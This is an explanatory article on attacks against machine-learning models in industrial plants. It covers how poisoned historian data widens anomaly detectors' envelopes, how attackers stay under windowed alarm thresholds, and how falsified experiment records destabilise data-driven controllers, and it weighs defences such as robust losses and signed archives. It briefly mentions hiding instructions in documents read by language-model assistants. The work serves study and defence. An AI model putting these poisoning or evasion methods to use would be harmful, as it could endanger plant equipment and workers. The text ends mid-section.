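# Adversarial threats to AI in operational technology: poisoned data, manipulated sensors, stolen models and compromised suppliers

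## Machine learning in industrial plants and how it can be attacked

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the motors of a factory. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the term to programmable systems that interact with the physical environment and to those that manage such systems. Engineers have long run this equipment on fixed rules and hand-written equations, but they increasingly add machine-learning models trained on recorded plant data.

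That dependence on data gives an attacker new openings. Someone who can alter the records engineers use to build a model, or the measurements it later receives, can change its output without editing the model directly. Someone who copies the model can practise an attack on the copy. A plant that buys its model or downloads parts of it also installs anything an intruder at the supplier has added to it. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Much of what researchers know about these attacks in industrial plants comes from a few small test installations and simulations.

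### From the tank to the model

A water tank might have an inlet valve, an outlet pump and a level sensor. The sensor sends the level to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a control loop in real time. The PLC opens the valve when the level falls below a lower limit and closes it when the level rises above an upper limit. Parts that act on the process, such as valves and pumps, are called actuators.

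The PLC also reports the level and the state of the valve to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, the software staff use to program and supervise the PLCs. An operator screen displays the current value, and a database called the historian stores it. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes this layout and places the attack detector on the same side of the network as the SCADA system and the historian. The detector therefore works on a copy of the measurement that has already passed through the PLC.

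Other models never receive the live value. Engineers often build them from historian exports, archived sensor traces, alarm logs and operators' notes, as Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination*. A tank level recorded in March may end up in a model that goes into service in September, after several people and programs have handled the file.

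Engineers commonly describe this chain with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the machinery up to the business office. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, and PLCs are at level 1. Level 2 contains the SCADA system and operator screens for a single process or line. Level 3 contains site-wide systems, including the historian, and levels 4 and 5 contain the company's business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint government guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners dated December 2025, gives examples of models in use at nearly every level. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing. At level 2, models search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble, and at level 3 they use historian data to predict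 maintenance needs. Large language models mostly stay at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes work on data exported from lower levels.

A model's level in the control hierarchy affects both an attacker's opportunities and the harm an attack can do. A model inside a PLC can influence equipment within one control cycle, but its sensor data pass through few other machines. A maintenance model at level 3 usually acts through a person who reads its output, but its data pass through more computers, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of them to tamper with the data.

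### What the models do

Security researchers have paid most attention to anomaly detection, in which a model of normal operation raises an alarm when new data do not fit. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) reviewed 609 publications on industrial intrusion detection in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") and counted 130 new detection approaches in 2021 alone. Some of these detectors examine network packets, while others examine the physical process and can in principle detect an attack from its effects, however the intruder got in.

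A detector can be trained on examples of attacks instead of normal operation, but it needs a great many, and a working plant has hardly any. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) measured how many are needed in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, using packets from a miniature gas pipeline. With about 48,000 attack packets in its training data, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) detected 98.7 percent of attack packets. With 5,000, it detected about 44 percent. Three examples were enough for it to detect an attack that used a command absent from normal traffic, but attacks that falsified sensor readings required far more. No operator will stage thousands of attacks on a running plant to train a detector, so detectors that need only normal data are more practical.

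A soft sensor uses easily measured quantities to estimate one that is hard to measure. Kravchik and colleagues mention a related model that predicts the mass flow in an industrial boiler. Engineers retrain the model because the boiler's feed varies. Predictive-maintenance models estimate when a machine will fail. In a fictional planning example from CISA, the goal is thirty days' warning of a generator failure. A false alarm may only cause a bearing to be replaced too early, but a missed warning can lead to the loss of the generator.

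Cameras with image classifiers pick out defective products on a line. Learned controllers choose set points or actuator commands themselves, so a wrong output can reach the machinery without a person checking it. Language-model assistants summarise alarms or answer questions about manuals and logs. Unlike numerical models, these assistants take in text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document they will later process.

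### How a reconstruction-based detector works

The simplest process detector needs only two numbers per sensor. Wolsing and colleagues describe one called MinMax, which takes each sensor's highest and lowest values from normal data, widens that range by a margin, and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside it. For the tank, MinMax would catch an impossible level, but it would miss a level that stays at 50 percent while the inlet is open and the outlet pump is off, because 50 percent is an ordinary reading.

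To catch that, a detector needs a process model, which captures how the plant's variables depend on one another. Many researchers use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent measurements into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original measurements. Engineers train it on data from normal operation by minimising the squared difference between the measured and reconstructed values. It then reconstructs familiar combinations of values closely and, ideally, unfamiliar ones poorly. The difference between a measured value and its reconstruction is called the residual.

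Kravchik and colleagues turn the residuals into an alarm in two steps. Write *y* for a measured value, *ŷ* for the value the model expects, and *i* for the variable. At each time step *t* the detector keeps only the largest absolute residual:

r(t) = max over i of |ŷᵢ(t) − yᵢ(t)|

It then takes the smallest *r* within a time window and raises an alarm if that value exceeds a threshold τ, so every step in the window has to be above the threshold.

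Suppose the threshold τ is 0.2 and the detector covers the tank's level, inflow and outflow, each scaled so that its normal range runs from 0 to 1. At one step the residuals are 0.03, 0.25 and 0.05, so the largest is above the threshold. If the largest residuals at the next two steps are 0.22 and 0.18, the smallest value in the three-step window is 0.18. This is below the threshold, so the detector raises no alarm.

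Sensors are noisy, so the window prevents a brief spike from alerting an operator. But it also lets an attacker exceed the threshold repeatedly without raising an alarm, as long as one step in each window falls back below it. A longer window reduces false alarms but lets the attacker stay above the threshold for longer at a time.

Other detectors average the residuals instead of taking the largest one. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied one that squares the residuals, takes their mean over all variables and then averages the result over the window. Its designers set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the error on the training data. If one variable is off by 0.25 and the model rebuilds all the others perfectly, the maximum rule gives 0.25 in a plant of any size,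 while the mean squared error is about 0.021 with three variables and about 0.0008 with 82. An attacker can also make up for one bad variable under the averaging rule by improving the fit of the rest, but must reduce the largest residual under the maximum rule.

Researchers then score the alarms against the known attack periods. Recall is the share of attacks, usually counted in time steps, that the detector catches, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

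### Four attacks on the life of a model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy, divides the life of a predictive model into training and deployment stages. It sorts attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. The four attacks that matter most to plants fit into it as follows.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker controls | Effect in NIST's terms |
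|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training or retraining | Part of the training data | Loss of integrity or availability |
| Evasion | Deployment | Measurements that the model receives | Loss of integrity |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries to the model, or access to leaks from its hardware | Loss of privacy |
| Supply-chain compromise | Usually before the plant installs the model | A supplier's model, data or code | Depends on what the attacker planted |

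Integrity here means that the model does its intended job. A detector that raises no alarm during an attack has lost its integrity. Availability means that people can rely on getting the model's service in time. A poisoned detector that raises alarms all day is as useless as one that is switched off. NIST uses "privacy" to mean the confidentiality of both the model and its training data.

Backdoors fall into more than one category in the table. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker can plant the backdoor by poisoning the training data or tampering with a supplied model, and must later get the trigger into the live input.

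Poisoning works differently in detectors that engineers train only on normal data. NIST distinguishes attackers who can set the labels of training samples from those who cannot, but these detectors have no such labels because everything in the training file counts as normal. An attack record that slips into the file therefore becomes an example of normal behaviour, as Ozbek and colleagues observe.

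NIST sorts attackers into three classes by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of these but may be able to send the model inputs and collect its answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between. Experimenters choose the class to suit their question, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing which class they chose. Kravchik and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, arguing that states are often behind attacks on industrial systems and have the resources to learn these details. Ozbek and colleagues gave their attacker only the list of variables and the general design of the detector. Erba and colleagues assumed a weaker black-box attacker than NIST's, one that cannot query the model, because a failed test input would set off the alarm.

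An attacker's access in a plant depends largely on which wires and machines they have reached, and reading data is easier than altering it. Erba and colleagues describe three cases. An attacker who has taken over the SCADA system can read and alter every variable. One who taps the traffic but has broken into only one substation can read everything and alter a few values. The weakest attacker controls one substation, can neither read nor alter anything beyond it, and so has to invent a believable tank level without knowing what the rest of the plant is doing.

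### One false value or two

A further difference between experiments gets less attention than it deserves. It concerns whether the controller and the detector receive the same false value.

An attacker who controls a tank's level sensor can make it report 20 percent when the tank is nearly full. The PLC then opens the inlet until the tank overflows. The detector receives the same reading, so the false value must be low enough to make the PLC open the inlet, yet consistent enough with the inflow and pump state to avoid detection. Kravchik and colleagues consider this type of attacker.

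An attacker on the link between the PLC and the SCADA system can send the detector any level that looks normal. These false readings have no physical effect because the PLC still has the true level, so the attacker must cause the damage another way, for instance by sending a forged command to the valve. Erba and colleagues study this attacker. They leave aside how the process became abnormal and ask only whether false readings can hide its state. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, both changed the speed of the machines and replaced the readings that would have revealed the change.

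Kravchik and colleagues and Erba and colleagues disagree about which attacker is realistic. Kravchik and colleagues expect the attack at the sensors, which are spread over a wide area, while the PLC and its link to the control room are behind walls. Spare sensors do not help much, they argue, because they share the location, the protection and often the supplier of the originals. Erba and colleagues in effect argue that an attack on the network is realistic too, since pumping stations can be kilometres from the reservoir and the protocols linking them to the control room may lack authentication. An intruder on the historian or on the detector's own computer could achieve the same result.

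Each description fits some plants, but results obtained under one do not carry over to the other. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who controlled only some of the sensors found it very hard to do serious physical harm while escaping a neural detector. Erba and colleagues hid anomalies by altering a handful of readings. These findings are compatible because the attacker in the second study never had to fool the controller.

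### The plants on which researchers test

Hardly any of this evidence comes from working plants, whose operators rarely release data, as Lamberts and colleagues note. Studies repeatedly use the same three public datasets on water systems.

| Dataset | Process | Origin | Normal operation | Attacks | Variables | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment, six stages | Physical testbed | 7 days | 36 in 4 days | 51 | 1 second |
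| WADI | Water distribution, three stages | Physical testbed | 14 days | 15 in 2 days | 123 | 1 second |
| BATADAL | Water distribution | Simulation | 365 days | 14 | 43 | 1 hour |

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a room-sized plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) describes the plant and the eleven days of data recorded there. Its pumps, valves and sensors are real, so a detector that works on SWaT has handled noisy data from real equipment. The attacks were meant to make tanks overflow or run dry, burst pipes or halt filtration, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019).

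Many relations between sensors and actuators in SWaT are close to linear, which makes it an easier test than a chemical reactor would be. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) gives this linearity as the reason why principal component analysis, a linear method more than a century old, reached an F1 score of 0.879 there. The dataset also has a flaw that makes the test harder. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) compared the training and test records and found that a number of variables have clearly different distributions in the two, so a detector may raise false alarms simply because the plant was running differently when the test data were recorded.

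WADI (Water Distribution) is at the same university as SWaT and can take treated water from it, according to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026). WADI has more than twice as many variables as SWaT. Its attacks are short, lasting between 2 and 30 minutes according to *DAICS* (2020), which makes it a useful test of detection speed. However, it includes only fifteen attacks, so a single one can noticeably shift a score.

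BATADAL began as a detection competition that ran from 2016 to 2017. Its simulated year is far longer than any recording from the testbeds, but it has the drawbacks of a simulation, and *DKD-KAN* (2026) criticises its hourly readings and incomplete attack labels. The original attack files also contain readings that the organisers falsified by hand to hide the attacks, so Erba and colleagues, who wanted to add their own concealment, had to simulate the attacks again, at 15-minute intervals. Two papers that report scores on "BATADAL" may therefore have used different data.

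The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test problem since the early 1990s. It has a reactor, recycled material and strongly coupled variables, which the water datasets lack, and researchers can run it to dangerous pressures without hurting anyone. However, its built-in disturbances are faults, which do not adapt to the detector. Researchers therefore have to write the attacks themselves, and the results depend on how good those attacks are.

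All the recorded datasets contain far more attacks than a plant would face, which inflates precision. Most plants would go years without an attack. Erba and colleagues tuned a detector on WADI to a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.77, with false alarms in about 1 percent of normal time steps. Attacks make up nearly 6 percent of WADI's test record. If they made up 0.1 percent, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.06, or about fifteen false alarms for every correct one.

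Tuning also inflates the scores. A researcher can pick the threshold and window that work best on the recorded attacks, but a plant without recorded attacks cannot. Wolsing and colleagues suspect this is one reason detectors disappoint once installed. Most papers do not check their results on a second process either. The publications that Lamberts and colleagues reviewed used 1.3 datasets on average.

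An eleven-day record also cannot show how a plant changes over the long term. Pumps wear, sensors age and operators change their routines, so normal operation shifts, a process known as concept drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite a case in which two recordings from the same testbed, made at different times, differed so much that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer. The remedy was to retrain it on the new data.

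## Corrupted historical data and the wrong operating envelope

Engineers often train an industrial model only once. They export several weeks or months of readings from the historian, remove the periods when something was wrong, and fit the model to the rest. The fitted model contains an operating envelope, the range of joint values that it treats as normal. The envelope may be just a lower and an upper limit for one sensor, but for a whole plant it also covers combinations, such as a level that rises while the inlet is open. The envelope stays fixed until someone retrains the model.

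An attacker who can change the exported file can change the operating envelope without touching the running plant. This is offline poisoning, as opposed to poisoning models that keep retraining on live data.

### How bad records get into the file

Ozbek and colleagues describe two paths. In one, attack records get mixed in with normal ones because someone failed to label the incident, merged two exports carelessly or cut out the wrong stretch of time. Suppose the incident log is in local time and the historian is in universal time, one hour apart. An engineer who removes the hour given in the log deletes good data and leaves the incident in the file. At one reading per second, that leaves 3,600 bad records in the training data.

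In the other path, the number of records stays the same but their values change. An intruder on the historian or a faulty preprocessing script can rewrite them. For example, a script that fills gaps with the last known value makes a dead sensor appear to report a constant value.

A given change to the records produces the same fitted model whether a person made it deliberately or a script made it by accident. Checks that catch ordinary data errors therefore also help against attackers, although an attacker can choose which records to change and may know what the checks detect.

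### An envelope for one sensor

Suppose a temperature sensor has 1,000 clean readings that follow a bell curve, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. A common rule places the limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, at 44 and 56. The table shows what happens when someone adds readings of 62 to the file. Its last column uses a rule based on the median instead.

| Training file | Mean | Standard deviation | Limits from the mean | Limits from the median |
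|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean readings | 50.0 | 2.0 | 44.0 to 56.0 | 44.0 to 56.0 |
| With 10 readings of 62 added | 50.1 | 2.3 | 43.2 to 57.1 | 44.0 to 56.1 |
| With 100 readings of 62 added | 51.1 | 3.9 | 39.3 to 62.9 | 43.5 to 57.0 |

With 100 bad readings, the upper limit rises to about 62.9, so a reading of 62 passes as normal. The mean moves by only about one degree. Most of the increase comes from the standard deviation, which nearly doubles and which the rule multiplies by three. If damage to the equipment begins at 60, the original alarm would have sounded four degrees below that point, but the new one sounds only after the damage has begun.

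The lower limit has also dropped, from 44 to about 39, although nobody added any low readings. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, found a similar effect in a detector for electricity meters (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems). They falsified the training data only by lowering the consumption that some meters reported, and both of the detector's thresholds widened. An attacker who poisons data to hide dangerously high readings may therefore also hide low ones without extra work.

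An envelope can also be too narrow. Suppose a preprocessing script deletes every reading more than one standard deviation from the mean as an outlier. The same three-standard-deviation rule then gives limits of about 46.8 and 53.2. Roughly one ordinary reading in ten now falls outside them, compared with about one in 370 before. Operators soon stop trusting an alarm that goes off this often, and if the alarm also trips a machine, the plant shuts down unnecessarily. An attacker could get a similar result by deleting records of start-ups or heavy load, which are normal but uncommon.

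Even 100 bad records move the median, the middle value when all the readings are in order, only from 50 to about 50.3. Setting limits around the median also requires a measure of spread that resists extreme values. The table uses the median distance of the readings from their median, multiplied by about 1.48 so that it equals the standard deviation for clean bell-curve data. The upper limit then reaches only 57.0, so a reading of 62 still raises an alarm.

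Statisticians call such methods robust. They can be compared by their breakdown point, the share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. It is practically zero for the mean, because one sufficiently extreme reading is enough, and one half for the median. Below the breakdown point, bad data still shifts the estimate somewhat, as the table shows, and a patient attacker can exploit that shift.

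Corrupted records are harder to detect when each value is normal and only the combination is wrong. In the earlier example, a tank's level stays at 50 percent while the inlet is open and the outlet pump is off. If records of that state enter the training file, each sensor's limits stay the same, but the model may now accept the combination. Checking each column of the file separately would not reveal the problem.

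### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

Ozbek and colleagues, a group at Ontario Tech University, measured this damage on data from SWaT, the Singapore water-treatment testbed. After cleaning, they had 449,919 records of 44 variables, about 12 percent of them from attack periods. They trained eleven detectors on normal records, first with a clean file and then with files that they had contaminated in one of three ways:

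- Random injection adds attack records, drawn at random, to the normal ones.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records that lie closest to the average normal record.
- Feature-noise injection adds nothing, but disturbs some of the normal records with small random errors.

The contamination was 1, 3, 5 or 10 percent of the clean training file. For most detectors, that file came from a pool of roughly 277,000 normal records. One percent is therefore about 2,770 records, or about 46 minutes of recording, which is less than the misplaced hour in the earlier example.

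After each training run, they chose a new alarm threshold using clean data with correctly labelled attacks, then scored the detector on separate clean data. They averaged the scores over three random seeds. The table shows the F1 score after training on clean data and the largest drop in that score under any of the twelve combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What it treats as abnormal | Clean F1 | Largest loss of F1 |
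|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A 30-step sequence that it reconstructs poorly | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | A record in a sparser region than its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | A record that sees its 10 neighbours at similar angles | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | A single record that it reconstructs poorly | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | A record far from the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
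| One-class support vector machine | A record outside a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | A record that departs from the main linear patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based score | Values that are rare for each variable by itself | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | A record far from the large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | A record that a few random splits can separate | 0.733 | 0.000 |
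| Minimum covariance determinant | A record far from a centre computed without extreme data | 0.726 | 0.126 |

A detector's ranking on clean data barely predicts how it will perform on contaminated data. The LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that processes sequences, has the best clean score, but 1 percent random injection lowers it from 0.881 to about 0.440. The same amount lowers the nearest-neighbour detector's score to about 0.335 and the angle-based detector's to about 0.305, while PCA's score never falls by more than 0.045. For comparison, a detector that flagged everything as an attack would score about 0.22 on test data with this share of attacks.

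How each detector defines normal explains much of this. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the fifth-closest training record, so five planted records near an attack state are enough for that state to pass as normal, even if the file contains thousands of good records. PCA finds the few directions in which the whole dataset varies most, and a small share of odd records barely changes those directions. The histogram method and the isolation forest also average over a lot of data.

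The isolation forest's loss was zero partly because its picture of normal behavior was too coarse for corrupted data to degrade much. Even with clean training data, it missed about 42 percent of attack records, compared with 20 percent for the LSTM autoencoder and 14 percent for the local outlier factor. PCA and the support vector machine, which missed about 30 percent, are the more useful compromise. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, while the angle-based detector needed more than four minutes.

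Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a plant's operators trust its archive. The LSTM autoencoder's F1 score is about 0.07 higher than PCA's on clean data, but about 0.33 lower when their respective worst cases are compared. On F1 alone, PCA would be the better choice if the chance of such contamination exceeded about one in six.

Similarity-targeted injection did less harm than random injection at low amounts and about as much, for some detectors, at 10 percent. This is weak evidence about whether careful selection helps an attacker. An attack record close to the average of all normal records may not be close to any particular one, and the selection rule doesn't account for time, which matters to the LSTM autoencoder. At 10 percent, the method also has to use more than two thirds of the available attack records, which leaves little room for selection.

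Feature noise had almost no effect, probably because the noise was small. Its standard deviation for each variable was 15 percent of that variable's own standard deviation. In the temperature example, that means errors of about 0.3 degrees, and adding them to 100 of the 1,000 readings would move the upper limit from 56 to about 56.01. An intruder who rewrites an archive has no reason to keep the errors small or random. Ozbek and colleagues limit their finding to the noise they tested.

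The experiment may overstate the damage in a real plant. For ten of the eleven detectors, the researchers split the records at random, so an injected attack record may come from a few seconds before or after one in the test set. This is realistic if an attacker plants records of the same attack they intend to carry out. It is less realistic if a plant overlooked one incident and later suffers a different one, and the nearest-neighbour methods would probably do better in that case.

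Other features make the damage look milder. The attacks were not optimised against any detector. PCA's good result in particular may not hold against a cleverer attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite 2009 work by Rubinstein and colleagues showing that poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors by shifting what they treat as normal. The researchers also chose the final versions of the two neural networks partly for their performance under 10 percent similarity-targeted injection, an advantage most of the other detectors did not have.

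The clean, labelled data used to set the thresholds matter even more. A plant without recorded attacks is more likely to set the threshold from the training data, for example at the 99.5th percentile of the errors. Suppose 1 percent of the training records are attack records, all with larger errors than any normal record. The threshold then falls in the middle of the attack errors, and about half of those attacks go undetected, even if the contamination has not affected the model itself.

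These results come from one testbed, and the detectors were not tuned equally, so the exact ranking of the eleven may well change elsewhere. The broader finding is that a small amount of mislabelled attack data can ruin a detector that scores excellently on clean data. This is likely to hold more widely because it follows from how the detectors work.

### Controllers designed from recorded experiments

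A poisoned controller can cause the kind of danger that a poisoned detector fails to report. Control engineers traditionally build a mathematical model of the plant and design the controller from it. In data-driven control, they instead send the plant a test signal, record its response, and compute the controller directly from the record. Skipping the model saves work on plants that are hard to describe in equations, but it also removes a stage at which someone might notice that the data make no physical sense.

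Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, studied an attacker who alters the record of such an experiment. The attacker has the data and knows the design method but doesn't know the plant. Among alterations up to a fixed size, the attacker looks for the one that makes the engineer's method produce the worst controller, as measured on the true data. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used an algorithm that finds a good solution but doesn't guarantee the best one.

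They tested it in simulation on a flexible mechanical transmission, a standard problem in control research, with 512 recorded data points. The next table gives the share of 512 simulated designs that became unstable when the test signal was random. The table expresses the size of each change relative to that of the whole recorded signal.

| Change to the recorded commands | Measurements changed by 1% | By 3.7% | By 5.7% |
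|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

In an unstable design, the controller amplifies small deviations until something saturates, trips or breaks. Random noise, even at 20 percent of the command signal, hardly affected performance, so the harm comes more from the pattern of the changes than from their size. Russo and Proutiere call the attacker's changes minimal. That is a fair description of the changes to the measurements, but less so of a 10 or 20 percent change to the commands, because the engineer chose those and may well have stored them elsewhere.

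In the first row, where the recorded commands stayed intact, at most 0.2 percent of designs became unstable in any setting. This suggests that an engineer would prevent most of the damage simply by comparing the commands in the file with the original test plan.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) shows why that check is not enough. It proves that an attacker can make every linear state feedback controller fail by falsifying only the measurements, not the commands. In this common type of controller, each command is a fixed weighted sum of the measurements. The attacker doesn't need to know the plant or the engineer's method, only that the engineer wants a stable result.

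The principle is visible with one variable. Let *x* be the deviation from the desired value and *u* the command, and suppose the real plant follows

x(next) = 0.9x + u

Left alone, the deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step. The attacker replaces the measurements with those of an imaginary plant in which the factor is 2 lower:

x(next) = −1.1x + u

The engineer thinks the plant needs correction and chooses u = 1.1x, which appears to remove the deviation in one step. On the real plant, the same command gives 0.9x + 1.1x = 2x, so the deviation doubles at every step. Any other controller that looks stable on the imaginary plant also fails, because its overall factor is between −1 and 1 there but 2 higher, between 1 and 3, on the real plant. Digge and colleagues proved the equivalent result for plants with many variables and confirmed it in a simulated batch reactor.

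They also proved that a shift smaller than 2 carries no such guarantee, because some controllers would then work on both plants. The attack therefore has to be large. In the one-variable example, the falsified record shows a deviation that changes sign and grows at every step, while the real one would die away. In the reactor simulation, the falsified measurements soon moved far from the true ones. Digge and colleagues describe the attack as difficult to detect, because the data remain consistent with some linear plant and the design software reports success. But anyone who knows roughly how the actual plant behaves would have a good chance of noticing.

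The two studies may seem to disagree on whether false measurements alone can destabilise a plant because they set different limits and goals for the attacker. Russo and Proutiere allowed measurement changes of up to 5.7 percent and had the attacker aim for poor performance in general, while Digge and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes and had the attacker aim for instability. Together, the results favour checking that the commands in an experiment's record match the test plan and that the measurements look like this plant's.

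Both studies assumed linear plants, and neither attacked real equipment. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) extends the idea to controllers that compute their next actions from recorded data while they run.

### Soft sensors and maintenance models

Tests of poisoning on soft sensors and predictive-maintenance models appear to be scarce, so what follows is mostly reasoning from how they work.

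A soft sensor often learns from laboratory analyses, which a plant may run only a few times a day. Three samples a day give about 1,100 results a year, so an attacker could alter 1 percent of them by changing eleven entries by hand. This would cause a steady error in the soft sensor's estimate rather than a missed alarm, and an operator or controller would then correct for a problem that doesn't exist.

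Maintenance models depend on even fewer examples. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) points out that the operation, maintenance and failure records they need are often scarce, incomplete or inconsistent. If a plant has recorded twenty bearing failures, each one is 5 percent of the model's examples of bearing failure.

As in the temperature example, the error can go in either direction. If someone deletes the earliest failures, bearings seem to last longer than they do, and the model may recommend replacement too late. If a technician replaces a healthy bearing during a planned stop and the system logs it as a failure, bearings seem to wear out early, and the plant pays for parts and downtime it didn't need. Both errors can happen without an attacker, and either could go unnoticed for years until someone compares the predictions with what happened.

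### Filtering, robust training and provenance

Removing suspicious records before training can fail because the criteria for what is suspicious usually come from the same file. Suppose an engineer deletes every reading outside the three-standard-deviation limits and then recalculates the limits. With ten readings of 62 in the file, the upper limit is 57.1, so the filter removes all ten and restores the original envelope. With 100 such readings, the upper limit is 62.9, so the filter removes none of them.

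In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang found that, for classifiers, filters that the poisoned data can influence can be much weaker than filters fitted independently. A plant might base an independent filter on a supervised commissioning run or on the equipment's design limits. A filter with limits of 44 and 56 would remove every reading of 62, whether there were ten or a thousand.

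The attacker can still use values that the filter accepts. A hundred extra readings just under 56 would pass and would raise the upper limit to about 58. This is far less harm than before, and a defender can calculate it in advance for any given number of records. "Certified" refers to bounds of this sort, which Steinhardt and colleagues computed. But as in the example of the narrow envelope, a strict filter also deletes start-ups, heavy loads and other rare but legitimate states, so the detector raises alarms whenever they recur.

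Robust training keeps all the records but limits how much each can contribute. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee tested it with three years of hourly consumption data from 200 household electricity meters. Their detector combines the meters' readings into one daily figure and learns upper and lower thresholds for it. To poison the training data, they lowered the readings of 20 to 70 percent of the meters over three months.

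They compared several loss functions, which turn the error at each training point into a penalty and so determine how strongly that point influences the fitted threshold. With the usual squared error, a point's influence grows in proportion to its error *s*. With the Huber loss, it grows the same way until the error reaches a chosen value β, then stays constant. With the Cauchy loss, the influence is β²s/(β² + s²), which rises at first and then declines towards zero as the error grows.

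In the temperature example, with β set to 3, the three compare as follows.

| Loss function | Pull of an ordinary reading, 2 degrees off | Pull of a planted reading, 12 degrees off |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 12 |
| Huber | 2 | 3 |
| Cauchy | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The Cauchy loss gives the planted reading less weight than an ordinary one, and Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee found that it limited the damage best. They measured damage as the money lost to an attacker who knows the threshold and always stays just inside it. Under their assumptions, taking 100 watts off the reading of each of 120 meters costs the utility about $35 a day until it is noticed.

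The stronger protection causes more false alarms when nobody has poisoned the data. On clean training data, the Cauchy version that they favoured raised a false alarm every 45 days on average. The Huber version reached 364 days, the value they assign when a test contains a single false alarm. Since they expect poisoning to be rare, they recommend Huber, even though it protects less well. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2024), in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, had already warned that some robust methods overcompensate in this way. Huber suits a utility that loses a little revenue to each missed theft, but a plant where one missed attack could injure people might reasonably accept the Cauchy version's eight or so false alarms a year.

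These figures may not carry over to a plant. Household consumption follows people's habits, whereas pumps and valves follow control logic, and this detector learns two numbers while an autoencoder learns many thousands. Abedzadeh's dissertation adds tests on water meters, which are more like an industrial process but still very different from a reactor. For models that estimate a quantity, as soft sensors do, Hammoudeh (2023) developed defences with provable guarantees, including some against an attacker who controls an unknown subset of the input variables. Such an attacker resembles an intruder who has reached some of a plant's sensors, but the defences would have to be tested on industrial data to show how useful the guarantees are there.

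Provenance checks verify a record's origin rather than whether its values look normal. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* proposes this kind of approach. In a plant, the historian could attach a cryptographic signature to each block of readings as it stores them, and the training program could reject any block whose signature no longer matches. This would expose later changes to the archive even if every altered value looked ordinary, which neither filtering nor robust training can guarantee. It works only if the intruder cannot obtain the signing key, so it depends on access control for the historian.

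Signatures don't protect against the contamination that degraded the detectors most in the SWaT experiment, which was attack records with missing labels. Such a record accurately shows what the sensors reported, so its signature is valid. To catch it, someone has to compare the data with a source outside the file, such as the incident log, the maintenance schedule or the memory of the operators on shift.

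## Poisoning models that retrain on live plant data

A model trained once on a fixed archive goes out of date as equipment wears and feedstock changes, so some plants retrain their models on recent data. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists common ways of updating intrusion detectors, such as training a new model from scratch as each batch arrives or adjusting the existing model's weights. Both methods use new sensor readings as training data, so an attacker who controls a sensor can poison the model without access to the archive.

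An obvious precaution is to retrain only on readings that raised no alarm. This keeps sudden changes out of the training data but lets gradual ones in, because the retraining is meant to follow gradual change.

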